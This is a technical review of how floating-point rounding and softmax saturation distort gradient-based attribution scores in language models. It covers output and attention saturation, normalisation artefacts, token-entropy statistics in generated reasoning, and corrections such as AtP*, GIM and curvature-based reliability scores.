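In exact arithmetic, the gradients of log p with respect to the logits sum to zero. When a computer rounds p to one, the chosen token's gradient becomes zero but the other tokens' gradients do not, so the sum is no longer zero. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that this failure stopped small networks from learning arithmetic, and named it Softmax Collapse.

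Dividing the softmax's denominator by the chosen token's exponential gives $1 + e^{-\ell}$, where ℓ is the log-odds. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, shows that in a format with b significant bits this sum rounds to one when ℓ exceeds b ln 2. If software computes the sum accurately and then rounds the final probability, the $e^{-\ell}$ term is still lost, but at a slightly higher p, because floating-point numbers just below one are twice as closely spaced as those just above it. Maaz gives the log-odds thresholds for three of the formats in the table, and the float16 row and the two columns of probabilities follow from the same reasoning.

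| Format | Significant bits | Log-odds above which the sum rounds to 1 | p at that point | p above which the finished probability rounds to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.9961 | 0.9980 |
| float16 | 11 | 7.6 | 0.9995 | 0.9998 |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 | 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 − 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 | 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 − 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, demonstrate the failure in 32-bit arithmetic with logits of 9, −9 and −9, which give log-odds of 17.3. The standard functions in Google's numerical library JAX return exactly zero for both the log-probability and the gradient at the first logit, but they still return gradients of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at each of the other two.

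Losing one term of the gradient can change the ranking and sign of attribution scores as well as shrink them. Suppose an attention head raises the chosen token's logit at a rate of 3 and its rivals' logits at an average rate of 1, for a log-odds score of 2. The MLP layer scores 1.5 purely by lowering the rivals' logits. At p = 0.999, the correct log-probability scores are 0.002 for the head and 0.0015 for the MLP layer. If the chosen token's term collapses to zero, only the effects on rivals remain, so the MLP layer keeps its 0.0015 but the head's score becomes −0.001. At a token with p = 0.6, where nothing collapses, the scores are 0.8 for the head and 0.6 for the MLP layer. Comparing the two tokens would suggest that the MLP layer became the main contributor and that the head began to lower the chosen token's probability. Dividing by the correct 1−p doesn't fix this, because the head's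 score becomes −1 instead of 2.

The error also has a typical direction. A component that raises every logit equally has a true score of zero, but after the collapse it receives a negative score. In *Grokking or Glitching*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) derive the related result that, in idealised classifiers, part of the uncancelled gradient lies along the average of the final matrix's rows, each of which produces one logit. Components that write in that direction are therefore the most likely to receive spurious scores.

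A simple test for the collapse divides the sum of the target's gradient over all the logits by the sum of the absolute values. The result should be close to zero, but after a collapse it is −1. Maaz ran a similar automated test on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, to check that the derivatives of each softmax output add up to zero. PyTorch's built-in function failed in 64-bit arithmetic on logits of 0 and 37, just past the predicted threshold. A computed log-probability of exactly zero is another warning sign.

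How often this happens depends mainly on the number format. Liu and colleagues trained a GPT model with 110 million parameters on web text, and in each step roughly 4,000 of about 130,000 tokens had a loss of exactly zero. Many came from templates, such as "org" in "example.org". That is about 3% of tokens, even though standard training at this scale used 32-bit arithmetic for the loss. However, Liu and colleagues did not use weight decay, a common technique that keeps a model's weights small. Barron and colleagues found in experiments on arithmetic that log-odds kept climbing without weight decay and levelled off with it. They describe such extreme log-odds as uncommon in standard large-scale training, so the 3% figure is a poor guide to other language models that use 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, though, an ordinary word ending can trigger the collapse.

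### Where software uses higher precision

Many programs run language models in 16-bit formats and switch to 32 bits for steps that are sensitive to rounding. PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision package* describes autocasting, which chooses a format for each operation. On Nvidia GPUs, autocasting runs softmax, log-softmax and cross-entropy in 32 bits. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, and for a single correct token it equals −log p. On CPUs, the 32-bit list includes cross-entropy but not softmax or log-softmax, and unlisted operations keep the format of their inputs. For Intel's Gaudi accelerators, Habana's *Mixed Precision Training with PyTorch Autocast* lists softmax and log-softmax as lower-precision operations and cross-entropy as a 32-bit operation.

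Autocasting therefore gives an analyst 32-bit arithmetic on all three kinds of hardware when the target is cross-entropy, but on only one of them when the target is a softmax probability. Without autocasting, for example when a model is loaded in bfloat16, 32-bit arithmetic is not guaranteed for either target unless the code converts the logits itself.

Converting the logits to 32 bits does not restore precision they have already lost. In bfloat16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the chosen token's logit and the next-highest logit both lie in that range, rounding can shift the log-odds by up to 0.125 and 1−p by about 13%, which is far too small to look like a switch.

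Rounding can also affect the targets differently. In Gemfury's copy of *PersistentSoftmax.cuh*, a GPU source file from PyTorch 2.0.1, the code can take 16-bit inputs, add up the exponentials in 32 bits and store the results in 16 bits. The gradient calculation then reuses the stored results. For softmax in bfloat16, a probability of 0.999 is rounded to 1 when the code stores it, so the chosen token's term is lost. For log-softmax, the stored number is about −0.001. The term is kept because bfloat16 is precise enough near zero that exponentiating this number in 32 bits recovers 0.999.

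Probability and log-probability rank components identically in exact arithmetic, but this code may rank them differently. Taking the logarithm of a softmax output does not prevent the collapse, but calling log-softmax directly does at this level of confidence. The file handles at most 1,024 values at a time and a full vocabulary goes through other code, so the example illustrates the risk but does not show what happens at a language model's output.

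Rounding can also erase small gradients after they leave the softmax. According to PyTorch's documentation, gradients too small for float16 become zero. The format rounds anything smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero, so at p = 0.99999 a gradient that would be 0.002 if the target were the log-odds becomes zero, while one that would be 0.02 does not. The profile then seems to concentrate on a few strong components. One can test for this by multiplying the target by 1,000 before the backward pass and dividing the scores by 1,000 afterwards in a higher-precision format. In exact arithmetic the scores would stay the same, so any component that reappears had been lost to rounding. PyTorch uses the same method, called gradient scaling, to keep small gradients from becoming zero during training.

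### Normalising scores that are close to zero

Dividing each token's scores by their total, or by the largest score, cancels the factor 1−p. This is a sensible response to the problem with raw scores, but it also magnifies any error that did not shrink along with them.

The three components in the earlier example have log-odds scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.5. If their log-probability scores contain errors of −0.0006, +0.0006 and +0.0002, their shares of the total at p = 0.6 stay at about 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. At p = 0.999, the same errors make the scores 0.0014, 0.0021 and 0.0007, so the shares become 33%, 50% and 17%, and noise alone has moved the MLP layer ahead of the attention head.

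Ordinary rounding in the backward pass rarely causes errors of this kind, because the rounding error is proportional to the number being rounded and so shrinks with the gradient. Errors of fixed size are more serious. They arise when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, as it does when computing 1−p with p close to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding p introduces an error of at most 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is negligible at p = 0.999 but serious when 1−p is itself about 10⁻⁷. Methods that score each component by the difference between two runs of the model perform a similar subtraction every time. If noise caused a shift, repeating the calculation in higher precision will change the normalised profile.

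Adding a small constant to the divisor has the opposite effect. If each score is divided by the largest score plus 0.01, the three components get 0.99, 0.74 and 0.25 at p = 0.6, but 0.17, 0.13 and 0.04 at p = 0.999. The order stays the same, but the scores are much closer together, and a reader could conclude that the mechanism has no dominant component. If M is the largest log-odds score and ε is the constant, the largest normalised score falls to one half when (1−p)M = ε, which in this example is at p = 0.995.

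Barron and colleagues analyse the same ratio in Adam, a training algorithm that divides each gradient by its recent size plus a constant. With Adam's usual constant of 10⁻⁸, the ratio stays near one until the log-odds approach 18.4. A constant that small is harmless for nearly all attribution scores. An analyst can tell that the constant is too large if the largest normalised score is well below one or if changing the constant changes the profile.

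Normalising a gradient map can also make tiny gradients look important. Sundararajan and colleagues mapped the gradients for a photograph that an image classifier labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994. The brightest areas were mostly to the left of and above the camera. Blacking out parts of those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.997. Normalisation had made gradients close to zero look as bright as large ones would. The output softmax cannot have misplaced the highlights, because its common factor scales all the gradients equally.

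Captum, an attribution library from Meta, guards against this in its image display by warning that the results "may be misleading" if the divisor is below 10⁻⁵, but it still divides. An earlier version skipped the division. A Captum contributor explained to a user who had raised the matter (andreimargeloiu, 2020) that normalising such small values might magnify noise or floating-point error. Skipping the division avoids that risk, but it leaves confident tokens almost blank, which brings back the raw-score problem. The warning also comes late. If the divisor comes from the largest score, and that score is 2 in log-odds, the log-probability scores trigger the warning only when p exceeds 0.999995.

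## What has been observed in generated text

About half the tokens in a language model's written reasoning can be nearly certain. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and collected more than a million tokens of output. They computed the entropy of the model's prediction at each position. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the vocabulary, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. Entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 at only 20%.

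### From entropy to the factor 1−p

Attribution scores for log-probability shrink with 1−p, and a low entropy puts a ceiling on that factor. For this derivation, let p be the probability of the most likely token and q the rival distribution over all the others. The entropy H then splits into two parts:

$$H = h(p) + (1-p)\,H(q), \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The entropy H of the next-token distribution has two parts. The first, h(p), is the uncertainty about whether the top token, which has probability p, comes next. The second is the uncertainty about which other token comes next if it doesn't. The second part cannot be negative, so h(p) is at most H. With natural logarithms, h(p) equals 0.01 at p ≈ 0.9987, so an entropy below 0.01 implies a top probability above about 0.9987 and a factor 1−p below about 0.0013. (There is another solution near p = 0, but the entropy is at least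 0.69 when the top token has a probability of one half or less.) With base-2 logarithms, the top probability would have to be above about 0.9991.

A top probability above 0.9987 does not guarantee entropy below the threshold. If a model gives its top token a probability of 0.999 and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 other tokens, the entropy is 0.015. The share of positions with a top probability above 0.9987 is therefore at least 50.64% and may be higher. The 0.9987 bound applies to the most likely token, whereas Wang and colleagues sampled tokens from the model's distribution. At positions this confident, sampling picks a different token less than once in 750 times, so the sampled token is nearly always the most likely one.

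An entropy of 0.672 is about that of a 60:40 choice between two tokens. The factor 1−p falls more than 300-fold from the likelier token in such a choice to a near-certain token, close to the 400-fold drop in the earlier example of a head at p = 0.6 and p = 0.999. Drops of this size occur often from token to token in a reasoning trace.

Rounding also matters in practice, because more than half of these positions have a top probability above 0.9980, beyond which a final probability rounds to one in bfloat16.

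### Other models and other kinds of text

Computer code can be even more predictable. Shi and Gao (2025), in *EARL*, fine-tuned a DeepSeek coding model with about 7 billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and measured more than 210,000 generated tokens. Over 80% had an entropy below 0.15. An entropy that low guarantees only that the most likely token has a probability above about 0.965, so the figure does not give the share of near-certain tokens. At the 80th percentile, entropy is below 0.15 in the Verilog, compared with 0.672 in the AIME mathematics solutions. Some of the difference may come from fine-tuning the model on the same kind of code.

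Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, sorted 45.9 million tokens from three reasoning models by entropy. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. This share doesn't put a limit on p, but the result extends the pattern to models with up to 32 billion parameters, all built on Qwen.

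Models may also be surer of text they write themselves. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) studies how models divide probability between connecting or formatting tokens and all other tokens. At some positions, the other tokens had so little probability that the entropy among them was undefined. This happened at no more than 0.2% of positions when models read reference solutions, but at up to 4.9% when they generated the text.

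### What the confident tokens carry

Wang and colleagues ranked the tokens that occurred more than 100 times by average entropy. The lowest-entropy tokens were often word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The highest-entropy tokens included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which they call forking tokens because the reasoning can branch there. In Verilog, "end" and "endmodule" had almost no entropy. These lists describe averages, but a token's entropy depends on where it appears. Shi and Gao point out that "begin" can be predictable in one place and uncertain in another.

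Generated text depends on the confident tokens. When Wang and colleagues made a model sample more randomly at low-entropy positions, it could produce nonsense. However, when they trained models by reinforcement learning on only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy, Qwen3-8B did about as well as with all tokens, and larger models did better. Output saturation may explain part of this. Each token's update follows the gradient of its log-probability, which contains the factor 1−p, so leaving out the near-certain half of tokens removes very little gradient. Saturation would not explain why larger models improved, or why training could also do without the tokens of intermediate entropy.

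To save computation, some researchers shorten written reasoning by deleting low-entropy passages as redundant, while others delete high-entropy passages as noise. Both groups report little or no loss of accuracy. In *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, Candussio and colleagues (2026) noted that almost no one had compared these methods with random deletion, so they did this with six models. They kept a fraction of each reasoning trace, fed it back to the model and made it answer immediately. Selecting whole sentences by high or low entropy was generally no better than selecting them at random. When they selected single tokens instead, keeping the low-entropy ones helped only in mathematics.

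The gain in mathematics came from numbers, which tend to have low entropy there. In one version of the test, where the remaining tokens kept their internal activations from the full trace, number tokens alone almost recovered the original accuracy on 2025 AIME problems with 10–20% of the trace. Other low-entropy tokens showed no comparable improvement.

Candussio and colleagues attribute the low entropy of numbers to the small number of possible digits. That cannot be the whole reason, because ten equally likely digits would have an entropy of 2.3 nats. Most digits in a calculation must also follow from what the model has already written.

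Some of these numbers may help only because they state the answer. In their own compression tests, Papamichalis and Ruane found that a quarter to a half of the accuracy came from answers already stated in the shortened reasoning. Once they removed those answers, no method of scoring tokens beat keeping a random unbroken block of text. They note that earlier studies, including the one by Candussio and colleagues, left such answers in. It is unknown how much this inflated the result for numbers. Even so, digits can state the result of a calculation, and an analyst who skips every token with a near-zero score may miss it.

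Papamichalis and Ruane also suggest why some researchers describe connecting words as decision points and others describe them as structure. They divide total entropy into uncertainty about whether to write a connective, which connective to write, and which content token to write otherwise. At one position in their constructed example, the model is uncertain whether to insert a connective and which one, but its choice of content is almost settled, with an entropy of 0.08. At another, there is little uncertainty about connectives, but the content has an entropy of 1.34. Total entropy is nevertheless higher at the first position.

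In models trained on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model, connectives and formatting made up 26–41% of the most uncertain fifth of positions, compared with 0–3% in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models. Large log-probability scores at words like "wait" and tiny ones at numbers like "12" are therefore a poor guide to where the model did the computation.

### Attribution scores at successive tokens

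Nobody appears to have sorted attribution scores by the probability of the token they explain. The nearest study is still *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, in which Cho and colleagues used sampled answers to ambiguous questions as the generated text. The features came from transcoders, auxiliary networks that approximate each MLP layer with a sparse set of features. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the attribution target for a generated token y was its mean-subtracted logit:

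$$\tilde z_y = z_y - \frac{1}{V}\sum_v z_v$$

The derivative of this target is 1−1/V for the chosen logit and −1/V for every other logit, however confident the model is, so output saturation cannot explain any of the findings. The next table shows what would happen if the study were repeated with log-probability as the target. Its second column is deduced from the identity for a single token, not measured.

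| Finding | Could 1−p explain it with log-probability? |
|---|---|
| The total size of the scores declines along the answer | Yes, if later tokens are more confident |
| Distant tokens share few of their top 100 features | No, although a change of rivals could |
| The distance between two tokens' lists of scores grows as they lie further apart | Partly, unless the analyst normalises each list first |
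| The model's earlier output gains influence relative to the prompt | No, if the analyst computes the shares separately for each token |

Multiplying all of a token's scores by the same factor cannot change which 100 features score highest, or what fraction of the total comes from the model's earlier output. That fraction equaled the prompt's at about position 25. The third finding compares two tokens by summing the absolute differences between their lists of scores. By this measure, tokens in the same answer were closer than tokens from different answers until they were about 13 positions apart, a slightly larger gap than when the comparison used shared top features.

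The low overlap between distant tokens may reflect a real change of mechanism, but a simpler possible explanation is that each position has a different chosen token and so a different target. A feature that raises the logit of a singer's surname need not raise the logit of the comma after it. Its attribution score can therefore change between positions even though its activity in the prompt stays the same. Internal saturation could also affect the scores.

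Cho and colleagues tested whether high-scoring features affect the output by scaling the activations of the ten features with the highest average scores over an answer up or down. Scaling them in the direction of their scores raised the mean-subtracted logits of the answer's tokens by 0.232 on average, and scaling them the other way lowered the logits by 0.093. Scaling random features had less consistent effects.

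Related tests gave mixed results. On questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, the rank correlation between the strength of the intervention and the change in logits was 0.31–0.52 for Qwen3-4B but only −0.04 to 0.08 for Qwen3-8B. In step-by-step mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, features from the first reasoning step had the expected effect on the second, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was close to zero for most pairs of later steps. A difference between two attribution profiles late in a text is therefore weak evidence that the model has switched mechanisms unless an intervention confirms it.

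Normalising attribution scores can remove the factor 1−p even when researchers do so for another purpose. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace a model's output back to the prompt through its earlier output. Many existing methods compute a list of scores over the prompt for each generated token and add the lists. Walker and Ewetz also score the earlier output, set negative scores to zero and divide each list by its total. A token that depends on an earlier one then inherits part of the earlier token's dependence on the prompt.

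They divide by the total to keep this flow of influence stable, but the division also cancels 1−p. Their method improved measures of attribution quality by up to 40% on average. It changes both the scaling of the scores and the treatment of earlier output, so the gain does not measure how much harm output saturation had done. They also worked with whole sentences to save computation. If the target for a sentence is its summed log-probability, dividing afterwards cannot undo the unequal weights of its tokens.

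Admoni and colleagues used a sum of this kind for whole answers and explanations. Their method differs from Cho's in how much each token counts. Averaging mean-subtracted logits weights every token equally, whereas a plain gradient of summed log-probability weights each token by 1−p. If a text had the proportions that Wang and colleagues found, and each token in the uncertain fifth were the more likely option in a 60:40 choice, that fifth would have more than 120 times the total weight of the near-certain half.

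Integrated gradients and LIME soften these weights. Admoni and colleagues' filter for punctuation and formatting does not, because it removes only prompt tokens and leaves the confident output tokens in the sum. The attribution method also had a large effect on their results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank correlation was 0.42 with integrated gradients and 0.18 with LIME.

### Whether predictable tokens settle earlier

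A model may really compute predictable tokens differently from unpredictable ones, and the evidence on word pieces and closing brackets suggests that it does for some of them. Broader evidence comes from the depth at which predictions settle. Researchers use a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the hidden state after each layer to get a provisional prediction at every depth. They record the layer from which the top token no longer changes. If predictable tokens settled early and unpredictable ones late, different components might well be responsible for them.

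*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that models predict function words, such as "the" and "of", in early layers and use later layers for content words, factual recall and reasoning. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) compares the whole provisional distribution at each layer with the final one and records the layer at which they become close. It describes simple tokens as stabilising in early layers and difficult ones in late layers, and uses the share of tokens that stabilise late to measure reasoning effort.

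*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) studies models that apply the same layers repeatedly and can stop at a different depth for each token. On educational web pages, the average depth was 3.58 for spaces, 3.81 for numerals, 4.16 for punctuation and 4.25 for words.

However, early settling has more than one possible cause. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, the early layers promote frequent tokens as guesses before the model has gathered much context. Function words are frequent, so when one of them is the right answer, the default guess happens to be correct. The prediction then appears to settle early even if the model does as much work on it as on other words.

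On simple children's stories, numerals needed the greatest depth of any token type, but on web pages they needed less than every type except spaces. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* attributes the reversal to simple arithmetic in the stories, which rewards extra computation, and to numbers on web pages, which are often isolated and impossible for the model to work out. A prediction can therefore stop changing either because the model is confident or because it has no more information to use, and output saturation occurs only in the first case.

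Many tokens also settle late. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) applied the logit lens to six open models. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and was over half in five of the models. If gpt-oss-20B were near-certain of half its tokens, as Qwen3-8B was on the AIME problems, at least 35% of its tokens would be both near-certain and late to settle.

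The comparison between models also shows no simple link between how predictable a token is and how early it settles. Llama-3.1-8B settled earliest, and in one run it fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens in a text of 2,048. This is consistent with predictable tokens settling early, since looping text is highly predictable. But gpt-oss-20B settled latest, even though about nine in ten of its tokens in one run had already appeared in the same text. Hu also found that the entropy of the provisional prediction falls in the middle layers, before the top token is final, so a model can narrow its options considerably and still change its first choice in a later layer.

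A model can settle on the same word at different depths. In an example from Lioubashevski and colleagues, GPT-2 XL predicts "artist" at two points in the same text, settling on it at layer 25 in one case and at layer 40 in the other.

Components may also be active at a confident token because they help predict later ones. In the compression tests by Candussio and colleagues, number tokens worked well only when they kept their original activations. Without them, the numbers did worse than a selection of low-entropy tokens. The researchers attribute this to the broken-up text, but it also suggests that the hidden states at those positions held information beyond the digits. A component that stores such information may have almost no effect on the next token, and a near-zero score for it would then be correct whatever the value of p.

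Settling depth depends only on a token's rank, so even a firm link between predictability and depth would not show that later components stop contributing. A token that becomes top-ranked at layer 25 with a provisional probability of 0.3 can still rise to 0.999 by the last layer. The later components that raise it have large effects on the log-odds, but log-probability scores would make it look as if the model had made the prediction without them.

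## Saturation inside the network

Unlike output saturation, saturation inside an attention head affects some components much more than others. It cuts off the gradient to whatever determines where the head attends, but not to the information the head retrieves. A change in attention can therefore change how the components rank in attribution from one token to the next, even with log-odds as the target. As before, numerical examples without a named source are calculated from invented numbers.

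### Gradients through a nearly one-hot head

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position it can attend to. The dot product of the query with key j gives an attention score $a_j$. A softmax turns these scores into weights $s_j$, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the target f with respect to the weight $s_j$. Then

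$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k\Big)$$

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) derives the same expression in terms of the value vectors. If $s_j$ is close to zero, the factor outside the bracket makes the gradient small. If $s_j$ is close to one, the weighted average almost equals $g_j$, so the bracket is small. A head with nearly all its weight on one position therefore passes almost no gradient back to its query and keys. The gradient to a value vector is proportional to $s_j$, so the value at that position receives nearly all of the gradient that reaches the values.

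Suppose a head that helps to predict a closing bracket divides its attention between the opening bracket and one other token. The head would add 2 to the log-odds of the closing bracket if all its weight were on the opening bracket, and nothing if all its weight were on the other token. The table compares gradient-times-activation scores with the actual fall in log-odds when an analyst sets either the opening bracket's value or the query to zero. Setting the query to zero makes the two attention scores equal, so each token gets a weight of 0.5 and the head adds 1.

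| Attention weights | Score of the value | Effect of removing the value | Score of the query | Effect of removing the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.014 | 1.0 |

The value's score is correct in both rows because the head's output is linear in its values. The query's score is nearly correct in the first row. In the second row, the query matters five times as much but its score is 14 times smaller, so the score is about 70 times too small.

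Another component with a log-odds score of 0.1 at both tokens would rank below the query at the first token and above it at the second. The problem also affects earlier components. One that supplied the information in the query would seem to stop contributing at the second token, while one that stored the bracket's type at the bracket's position would keep its full score.

### Recomputing the attention softmax

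In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) documented this problem in language models with up to 12 billion parameters. They looked for components that activation patching finds important but attribution patching misses. In one test, Pythia-12B completed "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain", and the replacement activations came from a similar prompt about Beijing and China. Attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. These were often the ones that changed the attention weights most when replaced, as expected when attention is saturated.

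Their correction replaces one step of the gradient calculation with an exact one. It puts the new query or key into the head, recomputes the softmax, and multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight:

$$\text{estimate} = \sum_k (s_k' - s_k)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_k}$$

In the bracket example, removing the query changes the weights from 0.999 and 0.001 to 0.5 and 0.5. The estimate is −0.499 × 2 + 0.499 × 0 = −0.998, which equals the true effect because everything after the softmax is linear. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two runs of the model. But this corrects only the estimates for the queries and keys themselves, so an earlier component that supplied the query would still receive its gradient through the flat softmax.

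Kramár and colleagues also found a second class of missed components, whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the target by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. Their remedy, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then averages the absolute scores. Blocking the layer responsible for the indirect effect gives a score of about 1, which raises the average.

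For the three neurons that GradDrop helped most, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two ratios support the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Cancellation also depended on the particular prompt, and averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of GradDrop, but an analyst who compares individual tokens can't average in this way.

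AtP\* combines both corrections. Kramár and colleagues measured how much computation each method needed to find the most important components of Pythia-12B, including the activation patching used to check each candidate. Ordinary attribution patching beat every alternative that did not use gradients, and AtP\* improved on it. They recommended AtP\* for single pairs of prompts. For averages over many prompts, they recommended the softmax correction alone for attention and ordinary attribution patching for neurons. They evaluated only how the methods ranked components, not how accurate the sizes of the scores were.

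The target for each pair of prompts was the negative log-probability of a single correct answer, so output saturation cannot have reordered the gradient scores within a pair.

### Several positions with the same information

The gradient to the attention scores can also vanish when a head divides its weight between positions. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, rewrite the softmax derivative as a sum over pairs:

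$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

In an example from Edin and colleagues, attention puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions with values of 1, 1 and 0. Lowering the first position's attention score moves weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays the same. They call this attention self-repair. Lowering the first two scores together moves weight to the third position and changes the output.

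In the bracket example, activation patching would show that removing the one-hot head's query has a large effect, which the gradient missed. Here, lowering one of two redundant scores has almost no effect, so the gradient agrees with a test of that score alone. As Edin and colleagues acknowledge, the small gradient is an error only if the analyst wants the joint effect of several scores rather than the effect of one.

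Every input contained cases in which an important head gave at least two positions a weight above 0.01 and its values at those positions had similar effects on the output. The average number of cases per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and dataset.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways. First, it recomputes each attention softmax at a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. For the head with weights of 0.999 and 0.001, this gives about 0.97 and 0.03, so their product, which controls the gradient, grows about 30-fold. Second, GIM treats the divisor in each normalisation layer as a constant. Third, it halves gradients where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied together, because ordinary gradients count the input's effect twice.

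Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark for finding the sub-network responsible for a behaviour. Each method ranks the connections between components, and the score measures how much of the model's performance remains as the evaluator keeps more of the top-ranked connections. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching and 1.56 for the better of two variants that integrate gradients. The benchmark measures performance as the difference between two logits, so it bypasses the final softmax.

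The attention correction may account for little of that gain. Edin and colleagues tested each change separately only in a related task, scoring the words of a prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B on yes/no questions, they measured how far the output fell after removing the top-scoring words. The drop was 0.72 with or without the softmax change, but only 0.49 without the fixed normalisation and 0.47 without the halving. The softmax change mattered in some other settings. For Qwen2.5-3B on hate-speech detection, the drop was 0.63 with it and 0.50 without it.

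### Curvature from the rest of the network

Flat softmaxes are only one source of the curvature that makes attribution patching inaccurate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measure this curvature for the whole network. Let δ be the change in a component's activation and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the target with respect to that activation. The error of attribution patching is

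$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L\,\|\delta\|^3}{6}$$

where L limits how fast H changes between the two activations. The first term usually dominates. Software can obtain Hδ with a second backward pass, without ever building H, so an analyst can add the first term to the original estimate at modest cost.

The same term gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the attribution-patching estimate $\hat\Delta$ and call the result a reliability score:

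$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Despite the name, a higher score means a less reliable estimate. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of all flagged estimates were that wrong.

The curvature of a neuron's own activation function is a poor substitute for the curvature of the whole network with respect to that neuron's input. Across three models, the whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

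Zhang and Wang conclude that AtP\* and GIM are incomplete because both methods correct only local effects. Their evidence is weaker for attention than for neurons. They tested local curvature on neurons, and for attention they patched the outputs of heads. Kramár and colleagues, however, designed their softmax correction for queries and keys.

For the median attention head, one second-order correction reduced the error by 72–90%, depending on the model. Errors were harder to correct for the most important components. The next table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The five-step version recalculates the slope and curvature at five points between the two activations.

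| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On Pythia-410M, one correction overshot because the activations changed too much for a second-order estimate. Factual questions remained difficult even with five steps.

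Curvature can substantially change a head's ranking. In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated tokens, had the seventh-largest effect in the names task, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a diagram of the top 20 heads would have left it out. The reliability score was 1.32, well above the cutoff. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

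The bracket example behaves similarly. For the query of the head with weights of 0.999 and 0.001, the reliability score is about 3.4, so the warning works. But one correction raises the estimated effect only from 0.014 to 0.061, while five steps give 0.97, close to the true effect of 1.0. When a softmax is this flat, its curvature at the starting point is almost as uninformative as its slope.

The warning is harder to interpret at confident tokens because Zhang and Wang used the log-probability of the correct token as their target. The first derivative of log p with respect to the log-odds is 1−p, and the second is −p(1−p). If a component changes the log-odds by d and the network is otherwise linear, its reliability score is therefore p|d|/2. A component that changes the log-odds by 2 scores 0.05 at "plat", where p is 0.05, and about 1 at "ypus", where p is 0.999. So a high reliability score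 at a confident token is evidence of saturation inside the network only if the target is a logit or the log-odds.

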